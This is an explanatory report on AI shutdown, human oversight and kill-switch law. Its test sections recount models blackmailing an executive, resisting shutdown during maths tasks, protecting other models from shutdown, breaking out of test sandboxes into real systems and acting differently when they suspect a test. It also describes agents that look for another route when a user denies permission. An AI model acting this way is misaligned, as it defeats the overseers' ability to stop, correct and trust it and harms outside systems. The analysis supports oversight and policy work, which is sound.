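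The team also tried the training on two small language models, using multiple-choice questions in which the model could give something up to delay its shutdown. The average probability of choosing to do so fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. These drops are encouraging for a first attempt, but the remaining probabilities are still far too high for a safety device.

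### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests making shutdown the AI's main goal, with useful work as its second choice. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*.

In Conitzer's design, the AI works inside two nested sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), with the off switch between them. Engineers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape it. An AI without such an ability can't reach the switch, so it settles for useful work. An AI that has one gets out and immediately switches itself off. For example, the switch could be a public website that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. If the AI ever gained free access to the internet, it would go there first.

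The valve is attractive because nobody has to notice that the AI has become dangerous. Most emergency procedures start with detection, and Anthropic's monitoring repeatedly missed half of its simulated attacks. Engineers could also add the valve to an AI they had already tried to make safe in other ways.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the design to work:

- Engineers have linked every dangerous ability to the switch, including those nobody has seen yet.
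- AI improves gradually enough that a model able to reach the switch appears before one that can break out of the outer sandbox.
- The AI really does go straight to the switch.
- People then stop building stronger models.

The third condition is doubtful for models trained as they are today. A model that has learned to complete every task might finish its useful work before switching itself off, and change a great deal in the world in the process. The fourth condition depends mostly on commercial incentives. A company whose best model kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and after a few rounds the valve would no longer protect anyone.

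Soares and colleagues warned that an AI that can't reach the switch might also manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. Conitzer adds that the AI might work well for years, until hospitals and power companies rely on it, and then reach the switch and shut itself down. He suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves, though it would be hard to know in advance which puzzles those are.

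### What models did in shutdown tests

Today's leading models were not built to any of these designs, so researchers have tested how they behave when a shutdown would interfere with their goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, a model read fictional company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office.

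In a simpler test, which Thorstad describes in detail, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

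Those models were instructed to solve the problems but had no instruction to allow a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its resistance to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

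Researchers at Google DeepMind think that unclear instructions explain most of this behaviour. They ran a similar but stricter test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediately going ahead with the shutdown as a failure.

| What the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
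| Shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. If it had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted then too, and resisted more when threatened with replacement. Its written reasoning also suggested other motives, often expressing concern about the unfinished task and sometimes raising the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time.

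This is good evidence against a survival instinct in those models, but it doesn't refute Russell's argument, which doesn't assume one. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is acting like the coffee robot. A clear instruction can override this tendency in most of the models tested. Developers should give that instruction, but they can't foresee every situation in which an agent's task might conflict with an order to stop.

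A model that complies in every test run may still sometimes refuse to shut down. When a test finds no failures in n runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Each figure in the Gemini table is based on 1,000 runs, so for a score of 100% that limit is about 0.3%. If a company's agents received a million stop orders a year, up to about 3,000 refusals would still be consistent with that score.

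Unclear instructions also explain the blackmail less well. Most of the models Lynch and colleagues tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement model shared the company's aims. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes treated self-preservation as important in itself and sometimes argued that the company would be worse off without them. Thorstad points out that none of the maths tests involved a task that could do serious harm, and that a single kind of task is a weak basis for predicting behaviour in a catastrophe. He is right, but the same limits are a reason not to take much comfort from the good results.

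Fortune (2026) reports on a related University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, and also mention possible "AI solidarity". Imitation seems the simpler explanation, but for a company that uses one model to monitor another, the cause matters less than whether the monitor would report a problem.

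### When models entered real systems

In 2026, models from four companies got into outside systems during tests. In the best known case, OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face in July, which prompted a kill-switch bill in Congress the same week (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

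Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the internet. They broke into real systems, and in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

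None of Anthropic's four cases involved a model fighting an attempt to switch it off, so they are not evidence that Claude resists shutdown. They do show models carrying on with a task despite signs that they should stop, as in the maths tests. None of the models concealed its actions, which is encouraging because people have to notice a problem before they can shut a model down. But four cases are too few to show that concealment is rare. If models hid their actions in a quarter of such incidents, there would still be a 32% chance (0.75^4) of seeing no concealment in four cases. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and the four cases don't include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

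Later models did much better in a test of similar behaviour. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This drop would be a great improvement if the models behaved the same way outside tests.

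### Does the model think it is being tested?

Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in a British government test, an early version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

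Models can behave very differently when they suspect they are being tested. In Lynch and colleagues' blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the restraint, because a model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but it is reason enough to be careful with good test results.

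If a model suspects a test in a share s of cases, the rate of bad behaviour that testers see is

observed rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious).

Suppose the model was also suspicious in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, although that figure comes from a different test. If suspicion made no difference, the rate of bad behaviour would be 3.1% whether or not the model was suspicious. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, all the bad behaviour would come from the other 4% of cases, and the rate there would be 3.1 / 4, or about 78%. The true rate in those cases is probably much nearer 3.1%, but the test alone can't show that.

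Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's models were told that their targets were simulated, and they did real damage partly because they gave too little weight to signs that the targets were real. A model may be more careful than usual if it thinks people are judging its character, but less careful if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise. Developers therefore need both to make tests harder to recognise and to train models to act as if the consequences might be real.

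Ordinary work would provide better evidence than a staged emergency. A company could send stop orders at random to agents doing routine jobs and record whether each agent stopped at once or did something else first. Because the orders would be genuine, the model would have fewer signs of a test to detect. After 3,000 orders without a refusal, the company could be fairly confident that its agents disobeyed less than 0.1% of the time in that kind of work.

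## Do human supervisors stay effective as more work is automated?

An agent that always obeys a stop order still needs someone to notice when it should stop. Companies and lawmakers usually give this job to a human supervisor, who watches the system or approves its actions. Automation tends to weaken what the supervisor needs to do this job.

| What a supervisor needs | How automation weakens it |
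|---|---|
| Information | The supervisor learns about the work mostly from the system |
| Time | The system acts faster than anyone can review |
| Skill | People forget how to do work they no longer practise |
| Authority | Managers who bought the system to save time discourage interruptions |
| A workable alternative | The staff and equipment that could do the work by hand disappear |

The engineer John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), argues that supervisors need some information from outside the system. A judge who receives a recommended sentence, for example, also knows the case law. Without such knowledge, a supervisor may just click "OK". Switching the system off isn't always a workable alternative. A self-driving car can pull over within a minute, but a ship might have to keep running for days to reach port.

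The term *meaningful human control*, used for effective human supervision, comes from debates about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and it was central to United Nations talks a year later. Philosophers have since proposed that whatever makes the decision must respond to reasons for and against the action, and that someone must own that process and answer for it. There is still no agreed definition. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) offers a more practical one, in which human involvement is meaningful if it improves the system's decisions. Researchers can measure whether supervisors meet this standard, and many would not.

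### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) used examples from chemical plants and aircraft to explain why supervisors struggle. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

Operators of an automated plant usually have to take over when something out of the ordinary is happening, which takes more skill than normal operation. But operators who have only been watching are out of practice and may overshoot with each correction. They also don't know the current state of the plant well. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on skills from their manual days, but their successors never acquire those skills.

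Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the supervisor can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A plant operator has only seconds to understand what is happening, whereas AI researchers have months to understand their own work, and auditors could test whether they still do.

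She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Automation bias

People who do pay attention may still trust the machine too much, a tendency called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

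### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

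*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Share of colonoscopies with a find | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
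| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The fall in the Polish study means that doctors found adenomas in about 6 fewer patients in every 100. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study wasn't randomised and covered only a few months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

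In Norway, neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors got significantly worse. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish estimate was a 31% fall for adenomas. This is good evidence that a loss as large as Poland's isn't typical. But AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

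*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as reassuring. Skill loss is therefore plausible but not inevitable, at least over months. Neither study tested doctors who had learned the job with AI from the start, the group that Bainbridge's argument gives most reason to worry about.

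### Approving what agents do

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while an automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

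Anthropic used these results to justify approving most actions automatically, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless, but the experiment suggests that many people approve out of habit.

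Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often. The sample doesn't represent all developers, but the gap matters because reading the finished code won't reveal that an agent deleted a file or read a password while writing it.

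Requests for approval sometimes do not make clear what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is inside the script. Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when denied permission, so the user may block one method without stopping the action they objected to.

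### How many people would it take?

Suppose a team receives 1,000 agent actions an hour and needs two minutes to judge each one. It needs

reviewers = 1,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 33 people,

all working without a break. If they alternate half an hour of reviewing with half an hour of something else, it needs 67. To cover nights and weekends with 40-hour weeks, it needs about 280. If the agents then work twice as fast, all these numbers double.

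The cheap alternative is to check a random sample. One person can review 30 actions an hour, or 3% of the total. The chance of seeing at least one of k dangerous actions is

P = 1 − 0.97^k,

which is 3% for a single action, 26% for 10 and 95% for 100. If the reviewer recognises only 13.6% of the dangerous actions she sees, as in Anthropic's test, her chance of catching any of the 100 falls to about 34%. Sampling can reveal a common fault, but it will usually miss an agent that wipes one database. If the review happens afterwards, the database has already gone.

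Risk-based review sends people only the actions that a filter flags as suspicious. If the filter flags 5% of actions, two people can review them. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter flags 89% of those, the reviewers would see a dangerous action about once every 11 hours, among some 560 flagged actions. They would again be watching for rare events, and the other 11% of dangerous actions would never reach them.

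A filter that judges each action separately can also miss a harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. An agent might have permission to read customer records and to post on a public website, but nobody wants it to post what it read in those records. A reviewer who sees only the post can't tell where the text came from.

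### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to:

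- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate.

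The phrase "in a safe state" is valuable because it should make designers of a hospital system plan for what happens to patients after the stop. But the article doesn't give supervisors a minimum time per decision or require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a company might still satisfy that wording with a trained person who has four seconds per case. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to confirm a computed decision adds only a veneer of oversight.

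None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as the trade association Leaseurope (2026) notes. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission published a package of changes in November 2025. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

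Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change little. Most coding agents probably won't count as high-risk, so Article 14 won't cover the approvals that Anthropic and Wu studied.

### Which remedies would help?

Practice without AI is the most obvious way to preserve supervisors' skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses.

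After the doctors in the Polish study started using AI, they still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If AI did cause the drop, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on their unaided work. For example, a doctor could examine each section of the bowel unaided, then switch the AI on for a second look before moving to the next. She would learn what she had missed, and the patient would still benefit from the AI, though the examination would take longer.

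**Planted errors** test whether supervisors are paying attention. Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. A software company could occasionally show its reviewers a dangerous request that does nothing if they approve it. If they stopped only 5 of 50, managers would know that human approval was offering little protection. The results would also help managers decide how long review sessions should be. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Telling reviewers immediately after they decide that an error was planted should reduce this problem.

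A **limit on systems per supervisor** protects the time available for each decision. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four agent sessions at once and checking in when necessary. That would be far too many if he had to judge every action. If the 1,000 actions an hour in the example came from 50 agents, each agent would need 40 minutes of review every hour, so one person could supervise only one and a half agents. Limiting decisions per hour would be better than limiting the number of agents, because a company could get round a limit on agents by giving each one more work.

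**Keeping people in roles that use the skill** is the most expensive option, because the employer gives up some of the savings from automation, but it also does the most good. People who still do part of the work know its current state, can take over quickly and can train their successors. They may also prefer working this way. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them. The expense is easiest to justify where a failure could kill people and there would be no time to call in an expert.

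### Can a supervisor make a good system worse?

A person in the loop can also do harm. Suppose a system makes the right choice between two options 95% of the time. Its supervisor corrects 60% of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 8% of its good decisions. Together they are right

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 90.4%

of the time, which is worse than the system alone. If the system were right only 70% of the time, the same supervisor would raise that to 82%. In this example, she does more harm than good once the system is more than about 88% accurate. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which the combination failed differently. The operators made the decisions anyway, and having to check the computer's advice only added to their work.

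In Anthropic's test, an automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers stopped 6 of them. Requiring both the check and a person to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Letting a person's approval override the check would have let through 800 commands that the check had blocked. So for routine commands, it is safer to let supervisors stop an action than to let them overrule a block.

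The argument is weaker when nobody has measured the system's accuracy, or when the automated check might share the agent's blind spots. It also applies less to decisions about what an agent should do. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Those rejections may not always be right, but they show that users are engaging with the plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

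A sensible division of work would have software run the fast, repetitive checks and enforce automatic limits like those Knight Capital lacked, while people approve plans, grant permissions and decide when to stop. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the responses about what would justify more autonomy called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Reversibility would help supervisors most, because a person who finds a mistake an hour late can still undo it. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, should require both a passed software check and approval from a person with enough time to think.

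## Who may order a shutdown under the law?

A company can switch off its own AI without anyone's permission, but a government needs legal power to make it act if it refuses or sees no problem. Congress has never passed a law for this, though the Commerce Department has already forced a company to act once. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the order later that month.

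The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the episode showed that the federal government has enormous power over AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complained in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that officials had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected people around the world. In July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give officials options in between.

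### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

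The revenue test could delay coverage of new models. If it applies to each model separately, a model released in February 2027 would have no revenue from 2026, so the law couldn't cover it before January 2028, and by then its developer might have replaced it. If the test applies to all of a company's large models together, the law would cover the new one immediately. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

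Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down". When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

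The department could issue an order after a "covered incident", which means that, outside testing, an AI system has done at least one of the following:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintentionally killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by removing safety restrictions without permission.

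Only the second of these sets a minimum amount of harm. Lieu describes the bill as a response to catastrophic risk, but a coding agent that switched off an inconvenient permission check might qualify under the fourth. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate. The trigger is also too narrow in one way, because strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster wouldn't be enough unless the model had already done something on the list.

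The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a shutdown, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their consent. The company must then act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance by audit, inspection or other means.

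A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would be severe for the smallest covered company, which might earn $1.4 million a day from its system. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, so paying the fine could cost less than obeying the order. The department also has to give the company notice and a chance of a hearing before fining it. The bill also lets the department refer a violation to the Attorney General for a lawsuit, which could be more effective than a fine.

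### An incident from detection to appeal

Suppose an AI company sells access to a covered model, and a freight railway uses the model to run an agent that schedules trains. On 1 March, an engineer at the AI company discovers that the agent has turned off the log of its actions. That probably counts as a covered incident, because the agent has hidden its actions from a monitor.

| Date | What happens |
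|---|---|
| 1 March | The company suspends the railway's account. |
| 4 March | It reports the incident to the department. The legal deadline is 16 March. |
| 6 March, noon | Officials find that other customers' agents have done the same. The Secretary orders the company to suspend the model for everyone. |
| 8 March, noon | The company's 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider run out. Asking doesn't suspend the order. |
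| 13 March, noon | If the company asked at the last moment, the Secretary's five days to answer run out. Silence counts as a refusal. |
| 5 May | The company's 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington for review run out. |

The model could therefore be off for a week before the department answered the company. The company wouldn't have to wait, because the bill lets it go to court at any time during the 60 days. A federal appeals court can generally suspend an agency's order while it considers a case, and the bill doesn't forbid this. If neither the Secretary nor the court acted, the order would continue, because it has no expiry date.

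For the public, the slowest step is the company's report to the government, which could legally have waited until 16 March. OpenAI's agents roamed the internet for four days in July, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Under a 15-day deadline, the episode could have ended before officials heard of it. A separate bill from Moran, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days.

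### What the bill leaves out

The bill may not cover the breach its sponsors cite as a reason for it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models they used was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. Lieu's copy of the bill is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain the poor fit.

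The government could still argue that the bill covers it. The bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as testing in a "controlled environment", and an escaped agent is no longer in one. But the exemption also includes "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so a company could contest the order. Congress could fix this by exempting only what happens inside the test environment.

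The requirement that a company offer the system to outsiders is harder to fix, because it excludes models used only internally. A company could have thousands of copies of an unreleased model designing its successor, and the bill would give the Secretary no power to stop them.

Firms with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt. This spares start-ups the expense, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. The $100 million threshold, like any fixed limit on compute, will also become less effective as algorithms improve, though the annual updates give the department a chance to adjust for this.

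The bill's biggest omission is copies outside the company's control. The Secretary can give orders only to the covered company, which can't switch off a stolen copy or published weights running on somebody else's servers. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized firm turned a licensed model into a criminal agent on rented hardware. That firm doesn't offer the agent to anyone, so it probably wouldn't be a covered company. The data centre's operator could stop the agent, but the bill gives the Secretary no power over data centres, networks or electricity companies. Ordering a power cut also raises the legal and physical problems Colgan and colleagues describe.

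### The bill's chances

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

They would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control both chambers. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and that he is also preparing a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure. But President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats took both chambers, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), and overriding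 a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation.

Support from both parties hasn't been enough so far. In September, the Senate blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut down their systems. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking AI agents, identifying who built and operates them, and letting people revoke their access. The guidelines would help when officials don't know whom to call, a gap in Lieu's bill, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

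### California's second attempt

In 2024 the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The requirement would have applied much earlier than Lieu's bill, which covers a model only once it is on sale. Like Lieu's bill, it was limited to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

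Two years later, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom changed course. His executive order of 18 September 2026 asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). He appointed four people, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and the Stanford professor Rob Reich.

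The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and independent testing during training as well as after release, which would let officials examine the unreleased models that Lieu's bill does not cover.

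Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of the current 15 days, and would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. A demonstration is much better evidence than a written plan. Giving the company the first chance to act is sensible because its engineers know the system best, but the law would need to set a deadline for containment. Otherwise, a company could spend days promising to deal with the problem.

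None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority. Some supporters have urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

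Congress could also override California. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most advanced models, would in its original form bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary of a version that would let states keep stronger rules, but she hasn't published a bill that matches it. The original wording doesn't clearly prevent a state from ordering a shutdown, but it could prevent the state from requiring the reports it would use to decide when to order one.

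### A judge first, or an official first?

Anthropic has proposed a very different test, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The test is in a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise.

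| Proposal or power | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | After a covered incident |
| California panel | The state | In an emergency, if the company won't act |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| Commerce's June order | Commerce Department | When it decides to restrict exports |

Unlike Lieu's test, Anthropic's would let a court act before anyone was hurt. It would also protect a company from an official with weak evidence or a political grudge. It suits a decision about whether to release a new model, when a week's delay does little harm, but it is too slow for an escaped agent, which could copy its weights in minutes while lawyers were still preparing their case.

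The two approaches could work together. An official could order an immediate shutdown that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it. Temporary restraining orders in American courts work similarly. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it then generally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it. Adding an expiry date to Lieu's bill would be a small change, and it would require the government to justify a long shutdown.

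### Europe, Britain and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Commission gained these enforcement powers, which are separate from the EU's rule on human oversight, in August 2026. They are better suited to taking a product off the European market than to stopping an agent within hours.

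The British government has rejected a proposal for emergency shutdown powers. American companies make most of the leading models used in Britain, so a minister there might have more success ordering a local data centre to disconnect a system than ordering its developer to stop it.

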